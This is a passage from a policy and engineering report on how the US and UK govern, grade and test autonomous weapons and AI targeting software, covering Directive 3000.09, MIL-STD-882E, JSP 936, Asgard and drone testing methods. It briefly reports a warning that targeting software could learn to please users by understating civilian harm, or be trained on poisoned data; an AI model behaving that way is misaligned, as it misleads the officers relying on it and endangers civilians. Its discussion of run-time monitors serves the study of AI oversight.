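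The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new and, as Scharre observes, isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and no senior official would have had to approve the cannon. As a safeguard, acquisition rules must now require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt. Scharre expects this to help stop weapons from slipping past the review.

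The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need", even for a weapon that clearly requires them. The directive's 2012 text listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and", but the 2023 text uses "or", so one official can now request it alone. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes, and Scharre calls it effectively an escape clause from the whole approval process. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers.

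As worded, though, the waiver lifts only the approval requirements. The Army would still have to test the drone and design it to allow human judgment, but the three officials would no longer have to verify that it had done so. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

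### What is known of its use

In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through senior review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that any that did had received a waiver. The statement is consistent with both explanations.

The Pentagon then became less forthcoming. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several months of questions in 2023 about whether any weapon had been through the revised process. Spokespeople declined to discuss particular weapons, without giving an explicit reason. In August, one senior official said that the process had started and that officials were applying the new version's rigour, but that the details were classified.

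As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress should know more than the public, because a law requires the Pentagon to report each year until the end of 2029 to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

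The Pentagon has good reasons to keep a weapon's capabilities secret, but an enemy would probably learn little from yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers. Publishing those totals would help show whether officials ever refuse approval. Without them, outsiders can judge the procedure only by its written rules.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions of the directive use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American government defended this wording in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A ship's crew facing 20 incoming missiles may have no time to approve each interception, while an officer planning to strike a building may have hours. A rule strict enough for the building strike could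 leave the ship defenceless. In the government's view, people can also exercise judgment before the weapon is activated, by deciding where, when and why to use it.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version specifies what level is appropriate or who decides. Liang wrote in 2026 that the phrase still lacked a clear definition. This is a practical problem for anyone trying to verify a weapon. Suppose the drone shows its operator each launcher for four seconds before attacking. Reviewers could disagree sharply about whether that is appropriate, and the directive wouldn't settle the disagreement.

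The policy could stay flexible if officials defined the meaning for each weapon. For the drone, they might require that a commander choose the search area using intelligence less than six hours old, and that an operator be able to recall the drone within ten seconds. Testers could check both requirements. The testable requirements for the Pentagon's AI ethics principles may help, since one principle includes the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". However, the directive doesn't require reviewers to write down a standard for each weapon.

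The vagueness also makes it easier for officials to overstate the policy. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### Software that falls outside the definitions

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to decision-support software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a critical gap. They reject the assumption that such software preserves human judgment merely because a person authorises the strike.

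Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a program that shows analysts a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target is about to move, the program offers a new plan using a munition with a larger blast radius. Officers still weigh the risk, but they rely on the program's estimates to do it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could corrupt the training data, or that the software could learn to please its users by understating harm to civilians. They base these warnings on experiments with advanced AI models rather than on known cases from combat.

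The boundary of the directive's testing rules is odd in engineering terms. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify potential targets and cue them to operators. If the Army puts a recognition program inside a drone, the testing rules apply to it. If the Army runs the same program on a headquarters server and an officer uses its output to aim a missile, the rules may not apply, although a false identification could kill the same people.

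There is a reasonable case for a boundary somewhere. Almost all military software informs some decision, and few people would want weapons testing for a weather forecast. Nor is decision support free of other rules. The law of war applies to any strike that relies on it, and Congress has ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mostly avoid the problem of breadth by focusing on software that generates targets or recommends lethal force. They want the directive to require:

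- a named person accountable for each engagement that uses such software
- careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting
- readable records of the software's reasoning
- a legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare.

The human review will achieve little if reviewers rely on the program's own output. Provided the records reflect what actually produced the recommendation, they could help investigators trace a mistake.

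Reclassifying decision support as semi-autonomous would subject it to the testing rules but not to senior review, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change. It would treat the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would give the Pentagon a reason to test the whole chain.

Noah Tan raises a different problem with the definitions in a July 2026 article in Just Security. Some weapons that can select targets by themselves count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires operators to do the selecting. The directive allows this because it classifies weapons by how the Pentagon intends to use them. It also forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category, but changing a setting might be all it takes to break that rule. Tan wants the Pentagon to tighten the existing definitions rather than start again. If it classified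 weapons by what they can do, officials would have to review the autonomous mode before anyone was tempted to use it in an emergency. They would also have to conduct more reviews, including some for weapons that never use that mode.

### The 2026 update

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify which barriers are unnecessary.

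A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rapid update, particularly one that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of using targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but the Army had them before 2003 too and still went to war without correcting a Patriot fault its own tests had revealed.

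The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. A separate law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they could learn of a revision before the public does.

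## Ranking software in a targeting chain by risk

Directive 3000.09 ties the standard of testing to the consequences of an unintended attack, but it has no scale for converting those consequences into an amount of testing. The Department of Defense (2012) provides one in MIL-STD-882E, its general system safety standard, which contractors must follow when a contract requires it. The British Ministry of Defence has had its own scheme for AI since 2024. Under either scheme, software that picks targets can get a fairly low risk grade because a person approves the strike.

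### Why software has its own scale

For most hazards, 882E defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. There are four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill or totally disable someone, do irreversible environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partially disabled, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible.

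Probability is harder to pin down, because it depends on what engineers count. In the standard's example levels, a mishap is "frequent" at a rate of one in ten or more, "remote" between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and "improbable" below that. Engineers can calculate the rate per missile firing, per flight hour or per something else. The two fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit all three levels:

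| What engineers count | Shootdown rate | Probability | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 1 in 5.5 | Frequent | High |
| 41,000 friendly flights | 1 in 20,500 | Remote | Serious |
| 2,460,000 possible observations | 1 in 1,230,000 | Improbable | Medium |

Each calculation is correct, so a programme could choose its risk level by deciding what to count after seeing the results. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, which at least lets a reviewer see the choice.

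Those rates come from a past war. Before a system has such a record, engineers can often estimate how a mechanical part will fail from the history of similar parts. But software is usually written for one application, and 882E describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine. It therefore replaces probability, for software, with the degree of control the software has over hardware. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this approach as unique to 882E.

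### The matrix

The standard has five software control categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing and nobody can safely intervene to prevent a mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. The category also covers software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent a mishap.
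3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or it produces safety-critical information for critical decisions. Either way, the system has redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard.
4. Influential: the software produces "safety-related" information that an operator uses to make decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap.
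5. No safety impact: the software neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides information that matters for safety.

"Autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" have different meanings in 882E and Directive 3000.09. If a person picks a target for a homing missile, the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous. But if nobody can stop the missile after launch, its guidance software could be autonomous under 882E.

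The matrix combines control with severity to give a software criticality index, on which 1 is the most critical:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

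The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum amount of analysis and testing. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 omits the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

A programme can skip this work if it records the gap as a risk: High for index 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but this agreement isn't required for a Medium risk. Grading software as lower risk therefore reduces the work required and makes that work easier to skip.

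The severity scale puts a mishap that kills one person in the same catastrophic column as one that kills 100. Because almost any function in a targeting chain could contribute to a death, nearly all of them belong in that column, and the index depends almost entirely on the control category.

### Grading a chain of five nodes

Suppose a headquarters uses a network to hunt for mobile missile launchers. Sensor fusion software merges reports from drones and radars into tracks, and recognition software labels each track. Ranking software lists the suspected launchers by urgency, and pairing software suggests a weapon for each. An officer approves or rejects the strike, and release software sends the fire command. The hazard is a missile that kills civilians, so the severity is catastrophic at every node.

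The control categories are open to argument. This table gives a lower and a higher grade that someone could defend for each node, with the resulting index in brackets:

| Node | Possible error | Lower grade | Higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Merges a lorry's track with a launcher's | Influential (3) | Semi-autonomous (1) |
| Target recogniser | Labels a lorry as a launcher | Influential (3) | Semi-autonomous (1) |
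| Target ranker | Puts the lorry first, leaving little time to check it | Influential (3) | Semi-autonomous (1) |
| Weapon pairing | Suggests a weapon whose blast would reach nearby houses | Influential (3) | Redundant fault tolerant (2) |
| Release | Sends a fire command that nobody approved | Redundant fault tolerant (2) | Autonomous (1) |

The higher grade for weapon pairing depends on a weapons officer and a separate program both checking the blast radius. Without those checks, pairing would belong in the same grade as the three nodes above it.

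A programme manager could defend the lower grades by pointing out that the first four programs only inform the officer. No missile flies unless the officer acts, so the officer doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap. On that reasoning, each of the four gets index 3, and nobody has to analyse its design or code. The release software gets more scrutiny, although in normal use it only passes on a decision that the other four have shaped. If the recogniser had labelled the lorry correctly, the officer would never have seen it on a target list.

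### Does the officer justify the lower grade?

The standard's definitions support the higher grade. It defines "safety-related" as applying to things with marginal or negligible consequences. Information that could get someone killed is "safety-critical", a term the description of influential software doesn't use. However, the matrix gives an index for influential software with catastrophic consequences, a combination the definitions would rule out if read strictly. A programme manager could therefore cite the matrix against a reviewer who relies on the definitions.

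The claim that the officer doesn't have to act is also weak. Once the recogniser has mislabelled the lorry, the officer can prevent the mishap only by noticing the error or by withholding approval for some other reason. The crew that fired at the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to doubt a symbol on a screen that their training had encouraged them to trust. The American government told the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

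Relying on the officer also conflicts with the standard's order of preference for safeguards. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. An officer trained to question the software falls largely into the last category, which programmes should avoid relying on alone for catastrophic or critical hazards.

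Still, a person between the software and the strike can make a great difference. An officer with a live drone feed, a list of protected sites and ten minutes to use them may well catch a mislabelled lorry. The release software also warrants the closest examination, since a bug there could fire a missile without human approval. If every program gets index 1, safety engineers can no longer use the grades to decide where to start.

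An appendix to the standard counts human actions as safeguards. Its example criteria rate a software defect as Serious if only one independent interlock or human action remains to prevent a catastrophic mishap, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain.

Adding people doesn't necessarily add checks. If three officers must approve each strike and each independently misses half of the recogniser's errors, one error in eight gets through. If the second and third officers just follow the first, half of the errors get through. The criteria don't make clear whether human actions must be independent, as interlocks must, so a programme could rate the defect as Low in both cases.

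A better rule would start with the higher grade and lower it only if tests showed that officers reject nearly all mislabelled lorries in the time they would have in war. If officers approve most of these lorries as targets, the recogniser's labels effectively determine what is attacked.

### The standard and learned software

Moving a learned recogniser from index 3 to index 1 achieves less than the same move would for hand-written software. The move adds analysis of design and code, but a neural network's code can be short and correct while the errors lie in millions of learned numbers that no reviewer can usefully read line by line.

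The problem is well known inside the Pentagon. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk giving the speaker's own views, noted that 882E contained no guidance on AI. The Air Force had drafted a successor, 882F, in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" because safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft included an unfinished criticality matrix for AI.

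Green also described 14 tasks, from requirements to testing, that the Navy engineer Bruce Nagy had written for AI functions. Which ones apply depends on how much confidence a programme needs. Green's list of possible causes of failure shows where extra scrutiny would help most: mislabelled training data, data without rare cases, and poor validation. To find faults like these, reviewers have to examine the data as well as the code.

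The Pentagon has since amended 882E but doesn't appear to have replaced it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that Change 1, issued in September 2023, fulfilled the first actions in the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm. They also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that 882F still needed approval. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites 882E with Change 1 in a safety supplement issued on 1 May.

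### The British rules

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers most AI that the armed forces develop or buy for a specific defence need. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it explicitly includes decision support, along with software that recognises objects in surveillance images. It excludes search engines and low-risk office tools.

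Each use of AI must have a rating for "ethical risk", a broad term that covers harm to people, unclear responsibility and unreliable performance. The project assesses the impact and likelihood of each risk together, and the rating determines who must approve the use:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally ministers |
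| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

AI used in physical attacks merits "special attention", and projects must refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit if someone at the top of the department needs to own the ethical risk. The rules on who approves a severe risk are public, but the exact criteria for rating a risk as severe are not. According to a military ethics website's resource page on *JSP 936*, the risk assessment toolkit is in Part 2, which isn't public.

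The level of approval depends on residual risk, the risk that remains when safeguards are in place and "working as intended". This is reasonable for a safeguard that engineers have tested, but the main safeguard for a target recommender may be the officer who approves the strike. As with 882E, an untested assumption about that officer could reduce scrutiny. If the project assumes that the officer will catch most errors, a recommender that could get people killed might be rated moderate, and the Army could approve it without going to a higher authority.

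JSP 936 addresses this problem, but only as good practice. Where AI advises an operator, projects should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much influence the AI has, and include that influence in the risk analysis. JSP 936 uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements, so a project could omit these steps and still comply.

The compulsory evidence is more demanding. Projects must:

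- show that the AI works across its operating envelope, including at the boundaries and in realistic unusual cases
- show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside the envelope
- test both old and new behaviour after an update
- keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification
- monitor the AI's performance and surroundings once it is in use.

They must also demonstrate performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. JSP 936 doesn't specify that level or list different tests for different ratings. This flexibility suits a rulebook that covers both personnel software and weapons, but two projects with the same rating could produce very different amounts of evidence.

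A project may be able to argue that its AI is no riskier than the people or older technology it replaces. For a recogniser, that argument would need a measured error rate for human analysts on the same task. JSP 936 also forbids a project from using AI if the gaps in assurance create too much risk. Under 882E, a sufficiently senior official can accept even a High risk.

In 2024 the ministry called these rules an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Projects that couldn't yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025), each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer responsible for AI. The ministry has to review the rules at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

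### Asgard

The British Army's Asgard network contains much of the five-node chain. According to *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025), its AI helps to identify and prioritise targets from "any sensor" and then suggests weapons. The Army tested a prototype in Estonia during a NATO exercise in May 2025. *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026* (Army Technology, 2025) describes Asgard as part of a £1 billion "digital targeting web" that the ministry plans to have running by 2027.

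JSP 936 covers systems like Asgard, whose role in physical attacks makes it a special attention case. The ministry should therefore have given Asgard at least one risk rating. The ministry doesn't appear to have published a rating, the name of the approving body or any test evidence, so outsiders can't tell how it has applied the rules.

Asgard may not always need a person's approval. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, states that the network currently has a human in the loop. But it also quotes a report in The i Paper that Asgard is "technically capable of running without human oversight" and that insiders didn't rule out such use in future. JSP 936 requires an analysis of the impact on people for every mode and level of autonomy. If the newspaper is right, the ministry should analyse the mode without human oversight even if it has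 no plans to use it. Under 882E, switching to that mode could move the recogniser from influential to autonomous, and from index 3 to index 1, without any change to its code.

### How the two schemes differ

The American matrix ranks software by consequence and autonomy, while the British rating uses consequence and likelihood. 882E treats likelihood as close to unknowable for software, and an estimate for a new recogniser may be little more than a guess. Using the American control category avoids that guess but requires another about how well people will check the output.

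Neither scheme has a separate scale for uncertainty, so a recogniser tested on 3,000 lorries and one tested on 30 could receive the same grade. British rules require the people who own a risk to understand and communicate uncertainty in fast-changing conditions. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, goes further and wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of AI risk. The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, but it doesn't cover those used exclusively for military purposes.

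Grading components separately can hide the risk of the whole chain. Suppose each of the five nodes has a 1 in 1,500 chance per strike of causing a wrongful death. That probability is "remote" by the American standard's example figures, so each node's risk is Serious. The chance that the chain causes such a death is about 5 in 1,500, or 1 in 300, which is "occasional", so the chain's risk is High.

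The American index applies to each software function. Analysing hazards across connected systems is an optional task under the standard that a contract must specifically request. But the standard advises programmes to reconsider the control category of older software when they connect it to other systems, and its appendix warns that ownership of the combined system can be hard to determine.

The British rating applies to a "use case", which could mean the whole chain or a single tool. Projects must consider failures that cascade from one system to another, but the published rules don't specify how large a use case should be. This could matter for Asgard, because the ministry has given 26 companies contracts to develop AI for the decision stage of Army targeting, according to Drone Wars' *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*. If each tool were rated separately,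 each could be rated moderate even if the risk of the whole network was major.

In both countries, the people building the system usually do the first grading. Under 882E, engineers on the programme assign the index, and a manager who is also responsible for cost and schedule decides whether to fund the required work. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) explains that any weapon American forces may use in joint operations needs a joint safety review, so outsiders see some of the results. In Britain, the project's own assessment determines how senior the approver must be, although large or ethically risky projects should have independent ethics assurance.

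A team under pressure to deliver therefore has a reason to choose the lower of two defensible grades. Using fewer grades, like the two risk levels in the Coons-Reed bill of 2026, would leave fewer boundaries to argue over but make each remaining boundary more important. An independent reviewer could instead check the grade before the programme plans its tests. For the five-node chain, the reviewer would check five control categories and ask what evidence shows that the officer catches errors.

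## How autonomous systems are tested before fielding

A risk grade determines how much testing a programme needs, but not how to do it. American testers can use the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) for autonomous systems. Engineers do developmental testing while they can still change a system. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary crews use the system in realistic conditions. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, oversees operational testing for major programmes.

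The guidebook is advisory. It assigns no duties and does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success. It covers systems that act physically on land, at sea, in the air or in space, and excludes decision aids that take no physical action. It would therefore not cover most of the software that put Christo on a target list in the Airwars story, or language-model agents that only draft plans for a headquarters.

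### From a mission to a test plan

According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. It recommends involving testers while officials are still writing the requirements. These should state, for each decision the machine will make, what information it needs, how to judge the result and in which conditions it must work.

Take the drone that searches 100 square kilometres for up to an hour and attacks any mobile rocket launcher it recognises. Its breakdown might begin like this:

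| Decision | What the drone must know | How testers judge it | Hard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search next | Its position and the ground already covered | Share of the area seen within the hour | Wind, jammed navigation |
| Whether an object is a launcher | Camera images, known launcher types | Launchers missed, lorries wrongly marked | Night, rain, nets, decoys |
| Whether to attack | The label, and who or what is nearby | Attacks that break the commander's limits | Bystanders arriving late |
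| When to stop | Time, position, state of the radio link | Seconds or metres past the limit | False navigation signals |

How a drone does a job can matter as much as the outcome. For example, a drone that finds every launcher but repeatedly crosses a friendly helicopter route is of little use.

Testers then list the conditions that could affect each decision. The guidebook's list includes cloud, sun angle, vegetation, wildlife, pedestrians and enemy tactics, and by its estimate the possible combinations could reach billions or trillions. Just 20 factors with three settings each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Testers can't fly them all, so statisticians vary several factors at once and choose the combinations that best show which factors matter. Later tests concentrate on conditions where the result is uncertain, because testers learn little when the drone is certain to pass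 or fail.

The test results serve as evidence in an assurance case. The guidebook asks those writing the case to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false even if the evidence for it is accurate. For the camera that made no errors on 3,000 lorries, one defeater would be that the testers had repeatedly filmed the same ten lorries. Once a defeater is recorded, someone has to answer it. The guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to calculate how much confidence the finished case deserves, particularly where parts of it rest on judgement.

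### What failure-free trials can prove

If the drone has a chance p of making a wrongful attack in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it has done so, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. If p were any higher, the drone would complete n trials without a wrongful attack less than one time in 20.

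(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that the drone's failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the total to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

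A drone that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the rate the requirement allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A programme therefore needs either a drone far better than the requirement or the money for many more trials.

Live testing also takes time. At four trials a day, 3,000 trials take 750 days. If engineers retrain the recognition software every 90 days, each version gets 360 trials, and a record with no failures shows only that its failure rate is below about one in 120. The quick reprogramming that Directive 3000.09 calls for therefore makes a long failure-free record harder to build.

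The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose one object in 100 in the war zone is a crane lorry, which the drone always attacks, and the test range has no crane lorries. The drone could pass all 3,000 trials and still wrongly attack one object in 100, ten times the rate the trials appeared to rule out.

### What simulation adds, and what it must show first

Simulation gets around the shortage of trials. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and could examine trillions of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage. It sets out a range of methods that a programme can arrange roughly in this order:

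1. The drone's software runs in a wholly simulated world.
2. The same software runs on the drone's own computer in real time, which shows whether it decides quickly enough.
3. Operators join in at simulated controls.
4. The real drone flies, but some of its targets and threats exist only in simulation.
5. The drone flies on a closed range where testers control everything it meets.
6. Crews use it in a realistic exercise.

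The later tests are more accurate but cover far fewer situations. The guidebook therefore advises testers to alternate between simulated and live tests, using many simulated runs to find where performance starts to drop and then flying their few live tests there. If the live and simulated results disagree, the error is usually in the simulation model, so testers correct it and repeat the simulated runs. They begin with single components, such as the camera and its recogniser, and add more with each cycle. Even then, some unintended behaviour may appear only in the field.

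A simulation must itself be tested before anyone relies on it. Pentagon rules require officials to accredit each one for a specific use, because a simulator good enough for studying turns and climbs may not be good enough for studying recognition. The guidebook recommends that simulations be government-owned, which makes them independent of the developer's goals, and that they run the exact software that will fly. Testers should compare the spread of simulated and live results as well as the averages.

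A small number of live flights is a weak check on the simulator, though. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will mislabel an object on 2 per cent of flights in rain, and testers make 50 live flights in rain. They would expect one error, and two or fewer would seem consistent with the prediction. But if the true rate were 6 per cent, they would still have a 42 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer. Recognition is likely to be a weak point because, according to the guidebook, representative data on foreign adversaries are hard to obtain.

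Combining the two kinds of evidence means deciding how much a simulated flight is worth. The guidebook suggests Bayesian statistics, in which analysts start from what they already believe and update it as results come in. One simple version counts each simulated flight as a fraction of a live one. Suppose the drone has a clean record over 100,000 simulated flights and 300 live ones:

| Value of a simulated flight | Equivalent live trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
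|---|---|---|
| Same as a live flight | 100,300 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| One hundredth | 1,300 | about 1 in 430 |
| One thousandth | 400 | about 1 in 130 |

Every row uses the same data, yet the bound varies about 250-fold. A reviewer should ask where the fraction came from before looking at the result.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also limit what the drone is able to do when its learned software goes wrong. In run-time assurance, a simpler, well-verified monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it near an unsafe state. For the edge of the drone's search area, it would work like this:

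1. Engineers define the unsafe state, which is being outside the area.
2. They work out how close to the edge the drone can fly and still be sure of turning back.
3. In flight, the monitor repeatedly compares the drone's position and speed with that inner boundary.
4. If the drone crosses it, the monitor takes over and flies a simple turn that engineers have tested thoroughly.
5. The monitor records what happened, so that engineers can find the cause.

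Suppose the drone flies at 50 metres a second and the monitor checks twice a second. The drone could travel 25 metres before the monitor detects a problem. If it needs another 300 metres to turn and its position estimate could be wrong by 100 metres, the monitor must intervene 425 metres from the edge. In a square area of 10 by 10 kilometres, the safety margin takes up 16 per cent of the area, leaving the learned software about 84 square kilometres to search. Real boundaries also depend on wind, height and fuel, and the guidebook calls defining them and checking them in real time a significant challenge.

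If the monitor, the turn and the stated position error are all correct, the drone stays inside its area whatever the learned software does, even after retraining. This doesn't show that the learned software works well, and false navigation signals could still cause the drone to leave its area.

The guidebook also states that a validated monitor reduces the strength of evidence needed for certification, and that such monitors can prevent breaches of the rules of engagement. This is reasonable for rules about time and place. But to stop the drone from attacking a lorry, the monitor would need its own reliable way to tell lorries from launchers, and engineers who had one would already have used it in the recogniser.

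### Formal verification

Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to establish what a system can and can't do. One common method is model checking. For the drone, the steps would be:

1. Engineers state a property exactly, such as "the drone never attacks after its hour has run out".
2. They build a model of its control logic. It might have five operating states, a clock that is running or expired, a position inside or outside the area, a radio link that is up or down, and a latest label of "launcher", "other" or "nothing". That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 120 combinations.
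3. A program explores every combination that the model can reach and every move between them.
4. If none breaks the property, the engineers have a proof. Otherwise the program gives them the sequence of moves that led to the violation, and they fix the design.

The Army could have used a checker of this kind to find that readying a Patriot launcher in automatic mode led straight to firing, but only if someone had thought to check for it. Hawley blames that sequence for the loss of the F/A-18.

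In the model, the recogniser can produce any label at any moment, right or wrong, so the proof about the clock holds however badly the recogniser performs. Proving that the labels are correct would require a complete specification, which a learned recogniser lacks. Checking every possible image is also impossible, since even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. For some neural networks, engineers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label of a particular image, but the original label may still be wrong.

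Any such proof also applies only to the model, and the real drone may differ from it. The guidebook warns that formal methods become expensive for large systems and may not suit complicated interactions with the physical world. It treats proofs as one kind of evidence in the assurance case, alongside test results.

### Gaps that the guidebook admits

The Department of Defense is candid in the guidebook about what testers still can't do well:

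- **Black-box components.** Testers may be unable to tell why a learned model produces an output. The guidebook's example is a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but brakes for anything in a certain shade of red.
- **Human-machine teams.** The available measures are not yet "comprehensive or mature". Reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what makes a team work.
- **Learning after fielding.** If a system goes on learning, its test results are only a snapshot, and it may forget how to handle rare but important situations.
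- **New uses.** Crews learned to drop the GBU-12, a bomb designed for targets like buildings, on moving vehicles. An autonomous system put to a new use has no crew aboard to adapt, so testers have to establish whether it can cope.
- **Missing tools.** Testers lack resources for recording how a machine reaches its decisions, and tools for comparing machines with trained operators are still in development.

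Testers have no mature way to measure how well humans and machines perform as a team, which undermines any risk grade that relies on an officer to catch the software's errors.

### The X-62A

The X-62A tests combined several of these methods in flight. The aircraft is an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that it made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Machine learning agents first controlled it in December 2022, and it flew against a live F-16 the following September.

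Engineers trained the agents in simulation, then used the flights to find where the simulator differed from the real aircraft. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved to nose-to-nose attacks only after establishing that those were safe. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a person very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

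The aircraft had what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a safety trip system. An official on one of the laboratory's projects credited its design with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. This quick turnaround is the main attraction of run-time assurance for testers, who don't have to establish each agent's safety from scratch when a trusted mechanism protects the aircraft from whichever agent is flying.

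The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Edwards describes the result as proof that aircraft can use non-deterministic AI safely. The flights show that this is possible with those precautions, but not how often the system would fail. Even if the software had not changed, 21 flights without a failure would only put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 13 per cent per flight.

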